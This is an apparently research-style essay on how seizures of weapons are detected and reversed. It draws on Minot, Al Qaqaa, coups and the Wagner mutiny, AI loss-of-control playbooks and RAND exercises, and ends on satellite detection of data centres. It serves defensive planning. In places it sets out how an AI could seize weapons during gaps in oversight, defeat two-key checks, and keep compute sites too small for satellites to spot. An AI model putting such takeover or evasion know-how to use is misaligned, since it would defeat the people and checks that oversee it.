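The Air Force puts extra security around an aircraft that carries nuclear weapons, but it put none around this one at Minot because nobody thought it carried any. An Air Force general assured the senators that the weapons had always been in the hands of American airmen. That was true, but it would have done little to stop a thief.

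Minot was an accident, and nobody was trying to mislead the crews. It is still informative about a seizure because the weapons were better protected than almost any others and were moved in full view of the people responsible for them. Conventional weapons are subject to looser rules and could easily stay missing for longer.

At Al Qaqaa, a weapons complex south of Baghdad, the delay was about a year and a half. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had been monitoring about 340 tonnes of powerful explosives there. According to the analysts Albright and Hinderstein, more than half of it lay in nine bunkers with seals on the doors, and the seals were intact when inspectors last visited in early March 2003, before the United States and its allies invaded Iraq.

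The IAEA learned of the loss from an Iraqi letter dated 10 October 2004, which said the theft and looting happened after 9 April 2003. *Letter dated 25 October 2004 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2004), which passed the agency's account to the UN Security Council, shows that Iraq wrote after the IAEA had reminded governments of their duty to report such items. Iraq answered this routine reminder within about ten days, after 18 months in which nobody had told the agency about the loss.

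Even then, people disagreed about when the explosives had disappeared. A defence official told DVIDS that troops who arrived around 10 April 2003 had searched 32 bunkers and 87 other buildings and found nothing under an IAEA seal. ABC News' *Video Suggests Explosives Disappeared After U.S. Took Control* describes footage of American soldiers cutting their way into sealed bunkers. The soldiers had no orders to secure the site afterwards, and a senior officer told the network that the division had nowhere near enough soldiers to do so. If the footage shows what it appears to show, at least some of the material disappeared after the army had found it.

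Inspectors can tell from a seal that somebody has opened a door only if they come back to check it. The war stopped the inspections and removed the government that owned the stock, just when looters could reach it. An AI that seized weapons during a war or a large blackout would benefit from the same gap in oversight, whether or not it had caused the crisis.

### What makes a seizure visible

In each case, someone found the problem by comparing what they saw with what they expected. For weapons, these expectations come from inventories, two-person custody, independent communications, and a human who expects the weapon to respond to commands.

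**Inventories.** A count reveals a missing weapon no sooner than the next time someone counts. If a loss is equally likely at any moment, staff count at intervals of C, and each count has a chance q of being done properly, then:

average delay before discovery = C × (1/q − 1/2)

A daily count finds a loss after 12 hours on average if staff always do it properly, and after 36 hours if they do it properly only half the time. A weekly count that is always done properly takes three and a half days on average, and finds a loss within 48 hours only two times in seven. The formula assumes that each count is a fresh chance to notice, so it underestimates the delay when staff repeat the same mistake every day, as the crews at Minot might have done.

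A military can count its weapons quickly when it is worried. After the Minot incident, the Air Force immediately checked every nuclear weapon in its custody. But an inventory records where a weapon is, and a robot that an AI has taken over may still be in the right place with the right serial number. Inventories are therefore much better at detecting theft than a takeover of command.

**Two-person custody** means that nobody may handle or release a weapon alone, so an attacker has to win over or deceive at least two people. The Air Force used to require crews to check serial numbers and sign a form each time a nuclear weapon changed hands. Before 2007, it dropped this requirement for bomber weapons but kept it for long-range missile warheads. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing it back. A crew that had to copy down serial numbers at Minot would have been much more likely to notice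 that it had the wrong missiles.

Automating the check avoids the lapses of people who get bored or assume that the previous shift looked, but it also lets an attacker defeat the rule by compromising software. If two copies of one AI model hold the two keys, a flaw or hidden goal in the model affects both, so the two keys give about as much protection as one. A person, or a system from a different maker, should hold at least one of the keys and keep a separate record.

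**Independent communications.** An attacker who controls a base's network could make the base look normal on a commander's screen. The commander needs a way to check with someone at the base that does not depend on that network, and a person must be monitoring the channel at each end. OpenAI sent its warning about Medicare to a mailbox for public tips, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The same delay after a seizure would use up almost three-quarters of a 48-hour response window.

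**A human who expects to be obeyed** is the most direct test of command and the only one of the four that reveals a takeover in which nothing moves. How quickly it works depends on how often people give orders. A crew that directs a vehicle all day would notice a refusal within minutes, while drones in storage may go months without an order. Commanders can shorten the gap by sending routine test orders and having someone on the spot confirm the result. These tests would detect an intruder who had locked the owners out, but not a weapon with a hidden loyalty, which would keep passing them until the seizure began.

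The table lists indicators that follow from each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Indicators to track | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories | A count that disagrees with the records; a late or skipped count; a broken seal; a serial number in the wrong place | Who commands a weapon that has not moved |
| Two-person custody | A handover with a missing signature; one person or system in both roles; a new exemption from the rule | An error or hidden goal that both keyholders share |
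| Independent communications | A site's staff contradict its automated reports; several sites go silent together; a warning nobody has opened | Events at a site with no people |
| A human who expects to be obeyed | A refused, late or altered order; a weapon that acts without one; operators who lose access to their controls | A system that obeys until the overt phase |

Most of these indicators appear during or just before the overt phase. They help people discover a seizure sooner, which is valuable when there is little time to respond, but they add little warning beforehand. Automation also weakens the fourth arrangement, because as armies replace crews with machines, fewer people are there to notice that a weapon has stopped responding to commands.

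### Indicators of a coming seizure

Advance warning has to come from the silent phase, when the traces are weaker and most have innocent explanations. An intrusion alone is weak evidence of a coming seizure. Cyprus Mail lists seven large data breaches at Australian companies between September 2022 and August 2026, and none was related to weapons. An intrusion is a better indicator if the intruder has reached systems that control equipment and hold little worth stealing, as Volt Typhoon did. It is better still if the same pattern appears at several units that have only their weapons in common.

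Another indicator is AI agents acting outside their assigned tasks. This behavior is more informative when an agent targets security systems or military suppliers than when it looks up an answer on the wrong website. Developers hold most of this evidence, and the Medicare case shows that they may find it only by going back through old records. People watching for a seizure would therefore need developers to report such episodes quickly, even harmless ones. Karnofsky's argument about isolated attacks implies that a lull in these reports would not be reassuring.

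Safeguards are easier to observe, and they can deteriorate for years before an incident. At Minot, crews had once marked unarmed missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 they used a sheet of paper. They had also stopped waiting for colleagues to finish a 45-minute check before hitching up the trailer. Inspectors missed these changes, but the Defense Science Board notes that the Pentagon had been receiving credible reports of declining attention to nuclear weapons for at least a decade.

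Skipped checks and other lapses in procedure make a seizure easier to carry out and harder to notice, but they are not evidence that anyone is planning one. The same is true when a growing share of weapons can fire without a human operator, or when many units depend on one supplier's software. These weaknesses are still worth tracking because they are public or easy to audit, and because commanders can measure and correct them without proving that an enemy exists.

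Network logs have to be kept for years to help investigators trace a long intrusion. In 2024, agencies were investigating Volt Typhoon footholds from 2019 or earlier. If a network deletes its logs after a year, investigators can't use them to find out when such an intrusion began or what else the intruder accessed.

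## Acting in the hours and days after weapons are seized

If nobody acts on the early traces, the response window is the only time left to undo a seizure. The window closes when the weapons have done irreversible damage, or when whoever controls them has become too strong to dislodge. It can last half an hour or several years.

### What sets the length of the window

The time available to act depends partly on how soon the weapons can do harm. A launch-ready intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour. A tank in storage needs fuel, ammunition and a crew, which may take days to bring together. Armies can gain time by storing weapons and ammunition separately, but this also slows their response to an ordinary enemy.

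Endurance limits the attacker instead. A small battery-powered drone flies for about half an hour, an MQ-9 Reaper (a large military drone) for about 27 hours, and an American M1 tank drives a little over 400 kilometres on a full tank. After that, someone has to refuel, rearm and repair them. Soldiers who mutiny can do this themselves, but an AI would need suitable robots or willing people. Armies still rely mostly on people for these jobs.

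The remaining factor is how fast loyal forces can organise. Suppose an AI takes over 200 robotic vehicles that carry a day's fuel. The nearest fuel depot is six hours away, and loyal troops need 30 hours to assemble. If the vehicles refuel at the depot, they will still be running when the troops arrive. If guards drain the depot's tanks first, the vehicles will stop after 24 hours, and the troops will find them stranded. The most important deadline is therefore the six hours guards have to drain the depot, although nobody could retake a vehicle by then.

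### Steps that can overlap

A response has five steps: confirm the seizure, attribute it, cut the command links, isolate the supplies, and retake or destroy the weapons.

**Confirming** means establishing that the weapons have stopped obeying, not merely broken down. Officials then have to agree that they face an emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members during a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a national crisis, so the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found no clear thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks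 for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Officials would hardly need a threshold to recognise an emergency if a column of tanks moved without orders, but they would need one if a single drone unit ignored a command.

Working out who seized the weapons can take longer than the time available to respond, and the choice of response may depend on who it was. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", an exercise by the research organisation RAND. The players advised the US president after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, they wanted to forestall a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both.

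In the exercise, the players learned a week later that AI agents had carried out the attack. RAND wrote that delay into the scenario, so it does not measure how long attribution would take. More usefully, the players looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, and named strengthening the defences of military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

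Cutting the command links stops weapons that need constant instructions. It does little to a weapon that carries its own software and already has its orders, and it may remove the owners' last means of regaining control. Designers can make this response much more effective in advance by having weapons land or shut down when they lose contact, rather than continue their mission.

**Isolating the supplies** means keeping fuel, ammunition, spare parts and charging points away from whoever seized the weapons. Defenders can do this without knowing who is behind the seizure, and a mistake usually does little harm because they can reopen a depot. It works slowly against a force that has already stocked up.

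Retaking weapons preserves them but takes more troops and time. Destroying them from a distance can start sooner, provided that loyal forces know where they are and still control weapons that can hit them. Neither stops the AI itself if it runs elsewhere. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it. Lifting containment too early roughly restores the earlier danger, so people may have to keep networks or power off long after the last seized weapon has stopped.

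Which steps wait for attribution matters more than the order of the steps. In a hypothetical case, confirming the seizure takes two hours, attributing it 24, cutting links three, isolating supplies 12 and retaking the weapons 48. Done one after another, the steps take 89 hours, and the attacker keeps its supplies until hour 41. If people start cutting links and isolating supplies at the same time, as soon as they have confirmed the seizure, they finish both by hour 14. Retaking the weapons still waits for attribution and ends at hour 74. The whole response is only 15 hours shorter, but the attacker loses its supplies 27 hours sooner.

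### How long human seizures have lasted

Coups are the best-documented seizures of armed force. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Officers outside the plot mostly want to avoid fighting on the losing side, so they join whichever side they expect to win. According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh found that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, and that successful plotters bluff other commanders into believing that most of the army has already joined them.

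He therefore emphasizes broadcasting. A coup "has to appear to be inevitable", he says in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, and plotters create that impression by taking the main television and radio stations and shutting down the rest. So a few hours of visible resistance can defeat a coup, because hesitant officers may then expect it to fail. The theory explains why many coups end quickly, but it applies only to forces whose members can choose sides.

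*Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) gives the broadest count of coups. It lists 457 attempts and counts an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. Just under half, 227, succeeded.

The seven-day test sorts coups into successes and failures. It does not show that governments have a week to respond. A coup that was irreversible after six hours and one that remained in doubt for six days both count as successes if the plotters stayed in power. The failures include attempts in which the plotters never gained control of anything. The cut-off can also affect how a coup is classified. In Burkina Faso, the presidential guard took power in September 2015 and gave it up about a week later. In these figures, overt seizures by armed insiders fail about as often as they succeed, so trying to reverse one is far from hopeless.

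Individual cases are better evidence on timing.

| Case | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempt in Turkey, 2016 | Soldiers block bridges in Istanbul at about 10 pm on 15 July | Soldiers on the main bridge surrender the next morning | About nine hours |
| Wagner mutiny in Russia, 2023 | The group's leader calls for a march on the evening of 23 June | He turns his columns back the next evening | About a day |
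| Fall of Mosul in Iraq, 2014 | Islamic State takes the city on 10 June | First US air strikes on the group in Iraq on 8 August | 59 days |

In Turkey, the plotters used tanks, helicopters and fighter jets. The general staff later counted about 8,600 soldiers on their side, or 1.5% of the armed forces. They had planned to begin at 3 am but started hours earlier after an officer informed the intelligence service. They took the state broadcaster but at first left the private channels on the air. About two and a half hours after the bridges closed, President Erdoğan appeared by video call on one of these channels, CNN Türk, and asked people to go into the streets. Soldiers stormed the channel later that night and forced it off the air for a time. Commandos also raided his hotel, but he had already left.

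The coup attempt in Turkey supports Singh's account, but loyal forces also had to deal with the rebels' supplies and weapons. The government said tanker aircraft had refuelled rebel jets in the air, which kept them flying longer. Loyal aircraft bombed the runways of the rebels' main air base to stop jets from taking off. The soldiers on the bridge eventually walked away from working tanks, and some had thought they were on an exercise.

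The Wagner mutiny advanced faster and met weaker resistance. Yevgeny Prigozhin ran Wagner, a private military company that the Russian state had armed for the war in Ukraine. His men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without a serious fight, while other columns drove north. They shot down several Russian aircraft and, by Prigozhin's account, came within 200 kilometres of Moscow. The government dug up roads to slow them. The mutiny lasted a day because Prigozhin accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus, and nobody knows whether loyal troops could have stopped him at the capital.

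People can take much longer to act when the decision is difficult, as the United States did after Islamic State captured Mosul. Iraqi units fled and left large stocks of equipment behind, and Iraq's prime minister later said the army lost 2,300 Humvees there. Islamic State had fighters who could drive the vehicles, and it captured fuel along the way. The United States ordered an aircraft carrier into the Gulf four days after the city fell, so it could have struck within about a week. But it waited until the group threatened the Kurdish city of Erbil and had trapped members of the Yazidi minority on a mountain.

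President Obama gave one reason for the delay that August, when he told *The New York Times* that early strikes would have taken the pressure off Iraq's prime minister, whose policies he blamed for the crisis. The president had known about the seizure and had the means to hit the group, but he waited partly for this political reason. The first strikes slowed the group's advance, but by then it had held the captured weapons for two months. Iraqi forces and their allies finished retaking Mosul in July 2017, three years and a month after losing it.

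These three cases differ too much to average. Turkey and Russia faced threats to the seat of government, and their leaders acted within hours. The United States responded more slowly in 2014, when the threat was to another country's government. If an AI seized weapons in one country, neighbouring governments might respond just as slowly, even if they could see that they might be next.

### Nuclear weapons

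A stolen tank is dangerous as soon as someone can drive it, but whoever steals a nuclear bomb may not be able to set it off right away. Many American bombs have permissive action links, locks built into the weapon that prevent anyone from arming it without the right code. On later versions, too many wrong codes disable the bomb. The United States began installing the locks in the early 1960s, largely because it kept weapons on the territory of allies.

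The locks give people time to recover or destroy a stolen weapon before the thief can use it as intended, though how much time is not public. A thief can still threaten to use the bomb, damage it or try to extract the nuclear material. The locks also protect a weapon only if the codes are kept somewhere else. An attacker who controlled the system that issues codes, or deceived the people who release them, could unlock the weapon. If an AI were inside a command network, a person who checks orders through a separate channel would therefore be a more important protection than the locks.

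Turkey has tested the custody of American nuclear weapons twice, first in July 1974, when its troops landed in Cyprus. Turkey and Greece, both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil, came close to war. By most accounts, the United States removed its bombs from Greek and Turkish aircraft on alert and moved warheads from Greek missile sites into storage. The US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly learned around that time that some American battlefield weapons still had no coded locks. No one had seized a weapon, but by acting in advance the United States added steps that anyone would have had to complete before using one, which would have given it more time to respond.

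In 2016, outside analysts estimated that the United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs in underground vaults at Incirlik air base in southern Turkey. After that year's coup attempt, the Turkish government closed the airspace, cut the base's mains electricity for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander on suspicion of helping the plotters. American troops kept custody of the bombs, the base ran on generators, and there is no public report that anyone tried to take them. This is reassuring about a plot that lasted one night, but the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote a month later that nobody could know whether the Americans would have kept control during a long civil conflict. Flying the bombs out would also have been hardest during those days, because the airspace was closed and the government did not know which of its officers were loyal.

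### Preparations for an AI

Gruetzemacher proposes a control for robots similar to the coded lock on a bomb, except that a robot would run until its permission expired. Autonomous machines would need fresh authorisation at regular intervals from infrastructure that people control, and the hardware would enforce this requirement so that new software could not switch it off.

The interval between renewals would put a limit on the response window. If people withhold authorisation D hours after a seizure, and each permission lasts R hours, then:

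longest time a seized robot keeps running = D + R

average time = D + R/2

With daily renewal and a six-hour delay, a seized robot would run for at most 30 hours, and for 18 on average if the seizure were equally likely to happen at any point in the cycle. With hourly renewal and the same delay, it would run for at most seven hours, most of which would be the time people took to decide.

With short intervals between authorisations, an enemy could disable a whole army of robots by jamming the signal, so commanders will want long intervals or exemptions for units at the front. Gruetzemacher presents the scheme as a condition that would keep recovery possible and says that it needs much more technical detail. It also depends on the authorising system being secure against the AI, which could otherwise issue its own permissions.

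He also recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor, but mainly for accidents. Against an AI that is deliberately resisting, he recommends a series of escalating steps, each of which needs approval from a higher authority. The steps range from isolating a single site, through cutting networks and disabling robots, to shutting down power systems that billions of people rely on.

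This division fits a seizure of weapons badly, because the opponent is deliberate but may act faster than officials can work through a series of escalating responses. Gruetzemacher allows for automatic cut-offs in extreme cases, such as when people can no longer carry out a response themselves. For weapons, it would make sense to go further and automate the less disruptive, reversible steps, such as locking depots and withholding authorisation, while leaving bombing and blackouts to people.

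He suggests taking a step up the ladder once the incident has done about as much harm as the step would. That works for a slow incident, but two hours after a seizure the damage may still be minor. It then makes more sense to compare the step's harm with the damage people expect if they wait.

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three ways the United States might respond, alone and at short notice, to an AI that has spread around the world. One is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings would weaken the effect, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations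 for an attack. The option looks even worse against seized weapons. Armies harden some of their equipment against this kind of pulse, so the detonations could black out cities and leave the weapons working.

Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer judges that it would be impossible to do this physically on any useful timescale, because there are too many alternative connections. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses may be more feasible, since American organisations run most of its central servers. But stored copies of the addresses would keep it working for about a day, which is too long if the danger comes in the first hours, and a capable AI might not need names at all. People would also lose a tool they need to organise a response.

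The last option is to release specialised AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to work but calls it highly speculative, and a program strong enough to win might itself escape control. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so preventing such a crisis is essential.

His pessimism applies only partly to a seizure. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better when people can identify specific targets. Seized weapons are usually specific targets, even if the AI commanding them is spread over many computers. People could stop a captured drone fleet by denying it charging points, without finding every copy of the AI.

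The "Robot Insurgency" players were not confident that the United States could manage even local measures. They rated the government's ability to shut down connected machines as poor and noted that it would need help from manufacturers, some of them abroad. One group said a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need a separate, trusted system to coordinate. Players in two runs disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous robots, because a crowd might also destroy machines needed for the recovery.

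These are informed opinions, not test results. Smith and colleagues counted 17 current or former government officials among the 50 players, and the rest were analysts. Each run lasted two hours and involved no attempt to shut down real robots. RAND has run such exercises 52 times across nine scenarios, according to Girven's account in its newsletter on advanced AI. Exercises can reveal which decisions are missing, but measuring how many hours a shutdown takes would require a drill with real equipment.

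Much of the planning is still at an early stage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, lists a suitable emergency plan for AI projects and governments as an open question. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, concentrates on choices made before any seizure, such as where people deploy an AI, what it can reach there and what it has permission to do. Restricting these would reduce the number of weapons an AI could seize, and so the number responders would have to check.

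### When the damage takes only hours

A conspicuous seizure helps defenders if the attacker has to hold something afterwards. Coup plotters need the capital, the broadcasters and the obedience of officials, and the government can contest each one for days. An AI that seized robots to defend a group of data centres would be in a similar position. Everyone would know where it was, and it would need electricity and spare parts for as long as it stayed.

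The visibility of a seizure helps defenders much less if the attacker needs only one strike. A missile salvo or a drone attack on a country's leaders could be over before anyone had confirmed that the weapons were out of control. Survivors would know what had happened, but too late to prevent that damage. Almost all the protection then has to come from measures taken beforehand: separate storage, coded locks and a person who has to approve the launch.

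Even then, the strike may not settle the outcome. It would alert everyone whose work the AI still relied on, and the survivors could refuse to do that work if they could agree on what to do. This makes communications that survive a first strike very valuable. In Turkey a phone and one private television channel were enough, but an AI that already controlled the networks might block both.

### An opponent that does not lose heart

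Many seizures by humans have ended because the people carrying them out gave up. The soldiers on the Istanbul bridge surrendered, and Prigozhin took a deal. An AI-controlled robot would have no family to return to and no fear of a court martial. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* summarizes Singh's argument that people on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Copies of one AI that shared information and goals would have little of that uncertainty.

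Officers, police and power-station staff would still be deciding whom to obey, and an AI could try to persuade them that resistance was pointless. The battle over expectations that Singh describes would continue, but only the human side could lose its nerve. A seizure with few human participants would also have fewer people who might leak it, as an officer did with the plot in Turkey.

Some differences favour the defenders. A robot force that depends on one supplier's software or one authorisation key might stop all at once if people could revoke it, whereas changing one officer's mind in a human army stops only his unit. Machines cannot improvise repairs as well as a trained crew, at least while armies rely on people for maintenance. An AI might also bargain. Gruetzemacher argues that credible plans for containment could deter an AI from trying to take control, although the AI in RAND's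 exercise did not communicate, and the players had no idea what it wanted.

The human cases are a poor guide to how long an AI would keep fighting, so it would be a mistake to plan on a seizure collapsing within a day because others did. They are more useful for predicting how the defenders would act, since the defenders would still be people with superiors to consult and political reasons to wait. After Mosul fell, 59 days passed before the first air strikes. An able government can take that long to act, and a more determined opponent would not shorten the delay.

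## Finding new industrial sites by satellite and power use

If an AI built its own force, warning time would start when observers detected its industrial sites, so anyone monitoring for this has to know how small a site can be found. The best public evidence comes from data centres, which such an AI would need as well as factories. Researchers already locate data centres from space and estimate their size.

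Epoch AI has published the most detailed method for finding such sites. Its researchers list candidate sites, examine satellite images of each one, estimate its power from the cooling equipment, check the result against permits and grid data, and buy new images as the site grows. Their directory covers just under 100 large AI data centres, whose computers can draw about 15 gigawatts in total.

### Listing the candidates

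Researchers rarely discover a data centre by scanning satellite images without a lead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts as sources. Epoch's researchers search by eye when a lead gives only a rough location. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

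The United States has no public queue of planned data centres like the one for power stations. According to *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, the data firm Cleanview's account of its own tracker, developers often use holding companies for as long as they can. Meta, for example, used one called Wildcat LLC. Because lawful projects do this, an unfamiliar company name is weak evidence that a site is suspicious.

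Existing lists also contain errors. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) took addresses from commercial vendors, matched them to mapped building outlines and checked aerial photographs to see whether each point fell on a plausible building. According to the paper, an address may belong to another building on the same campus, and new sites may be missing from the images.

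Satellites are much better at following a known site than at finding an unknown one. Scanning everywhere would avoid the need for leads, but it is expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing the contiguous United States once would cost about $120 million. The report's author, a trained imagery analyst, also doubts that people could reliably pick out even very large data centres without knowing where to look, because the buildings can be too generic.

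Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The figure partly reflects how much work its researchers have done, since Epoch covers the largest sites first and has concentrated on the United States, so the missing sites are not necessarily hard to see. Still, a careful search for legal sites, many of which their owners advertise, may have found only about half of total capacity.

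### Reading the images

Data centres are easier to recognise than most industrial buildings because of their heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a modern rack of AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat, so liquid carries it to large cooling units outside the building.

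An analyst looks for three kinds of equipment near a large, flat-roofed hall:

- **Cooling units** are boxes with fans on top, standing beside the hall or on its roof.
- **Backup generators** are smaller boxes without fans, usually in a row along the building. Some have visible exhaust stacks.
- **Substations** in the United States are usually open grey lots with transformers and cables. In China and the Gulf, many are indoors.

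A warehouse can have the same roof as a data centre, but it has trucks and loading bays around it instead of cooling equipment. Any one of these features can mislead. For example, a substation next door may serve another customer.

Cleared land and new roads appear much earlier. In May 2024, a satellite image of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, showed two fenced construction yards. Five months later, the developer Khazna announced that it was building the region's largest data centre there. A free image taken the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and a dark line. A sharper image later showed that the line was the start of a road.

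Analysts can then follow the work through foundations, steel frame, roof and cladding to the installation of cooling equipment. In April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something different by "steel structures", but anyone who took the announcement at face value would have thought the site was about four months further along than it was.

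The price of satellite images depends on how much detail an analyst needs. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers ten metres, are enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Identifying substations and generators takes images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and counting the fans on a cooling unit takes pixels of about 30 centimetres. Images taken during construction can show the floor layout for rows of racks, but the roof later hides it.

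### From fans to megawatts

Epoch's researchers estimate a site's computing power by working out how much heat its equipment can remove. They collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and size of the fans, and the floor space of each unit, predict its capacity well. They then calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

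IT power is the electricity that the computers themselves draw. The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW by standard industry conversions.

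Most estimates are less certain than this one. Judging by the specifications, true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, because the same unit removes different amounts of heat depending on how the owner runs it. Epoch's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could find. These checks are encouraging but limited, because only two used a known cooling capacity and Epoch adjusted the model after seeing some of the reference data. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

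These errors are tolerable when estimating warning time, because even a factor-of-two error shifts the estimate by only one doubling. Missing a site entirely reduces the warning far more.

Misidentifying the equipment is a more serious error. When Epoch's researchers first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious external cooling. Epoch expects that design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely.

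Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity, because chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry, updated in September 2026, lists the site at 237 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2028, a two-thirds increase in power and an about 4.5-fold increase in computing capacity. An observer who tracked only cooling units would miss most of that growth, since an owner can replace the chips without changing the outside of the building.

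### Permits, grid records and return visits

Observers can use permits to learn a builder's plans and images to see what has been built. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often list the number of generators and their capacity. Some also include blueprints and the owner's name. But plans change, and many governments do not publish permits. Generator capacity may also be much less than the site's full load, which is increasingly common at the largest sites.

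The remedy is to collect several independent estimates. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of each building's total power, some from direct reports and some from Epoch's own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

Comparing permits with images can also reveal a breach. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 in April 2025. The company began removing turbines after residents complained. By July it had approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. People could compare the number of turbines in the photographs with the number on the permit without knowing what the turbines were for.

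Grid records helped at the same site. The local utility had published a map with the capacity of two substations, one of 8 MW and one of 150 MW. A third, about as large as the 150 MW one, appeared in later images, and the Federation's analyst inferred a similar capacity. The utility had already announced that xAI had requested another 150 MW there. This was an easy test, because the utility had published the capacity figure that the analyst used for comparison.

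The more often observers check an area, the more construction time is likely to remain when they notice a new site. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so noticing one a few weeks late hardly matters. But xAI reportedly built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, inside an existing factory building, so there was no large clearing to notice. An observer who checked every three months might not have looked at the site until 91 days after work began, with only a month left.

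Clouds lengthen the delay. The formula for finding a missing weapon applies here, with the interval between images in place of the interval between counts. If a satellite takes a picture every 30 days and half the pictures are cloudy, the average delay is 45 days. With a picture every five days, about as often as Sentinel-2 passes, the average falls to about a week, but the images show much less detail.

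Thermal images can show whether a finished site is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, released one with 3.5-metre pixels that shows the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas. Another vendor, SynMax, reviewed a 50 MW building on a campus in Vineland with a reported start date of October 2025. In March 2026 it was still not operating, although its rooftop cooling was complete. Both firms have an interest in showing that the technique works, but it makes sense to check whether a site is running, because a completed building adds nothing to a hostile force until it runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that thermal images could also help to confirm that a data centre stays off after people order it shut.

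### How detection falls with size

All these examples are very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked in *How to Catch a GPU* at what size each method stops working. They measured sites in H100-equivalents, each of which needs about one kilowatt including the rest of the server. Their answer depends on whether the cooling equipment still looks unusual for the size of the building.

| Site size | Continuous power | Cooling visible outside | Similar equipment elsewhere | Chance of detection by satellite |
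|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large chiller plant | Rare on a building this small | Mostly found |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Much lower |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Small condensers beside a 12-metre container | Units like these serve 43% of US commercial buildings | Close to none |

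A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual enough to investigate. A site using a tenth as much power would have the same chillers as a hotel, so its cooling equipment would be less likely to stand out.

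The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is a test by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It caught every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis. No site in the sample lay between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might work well at 5 MW or fail at 9. Intelligence agencies may also do better than public researchers can.

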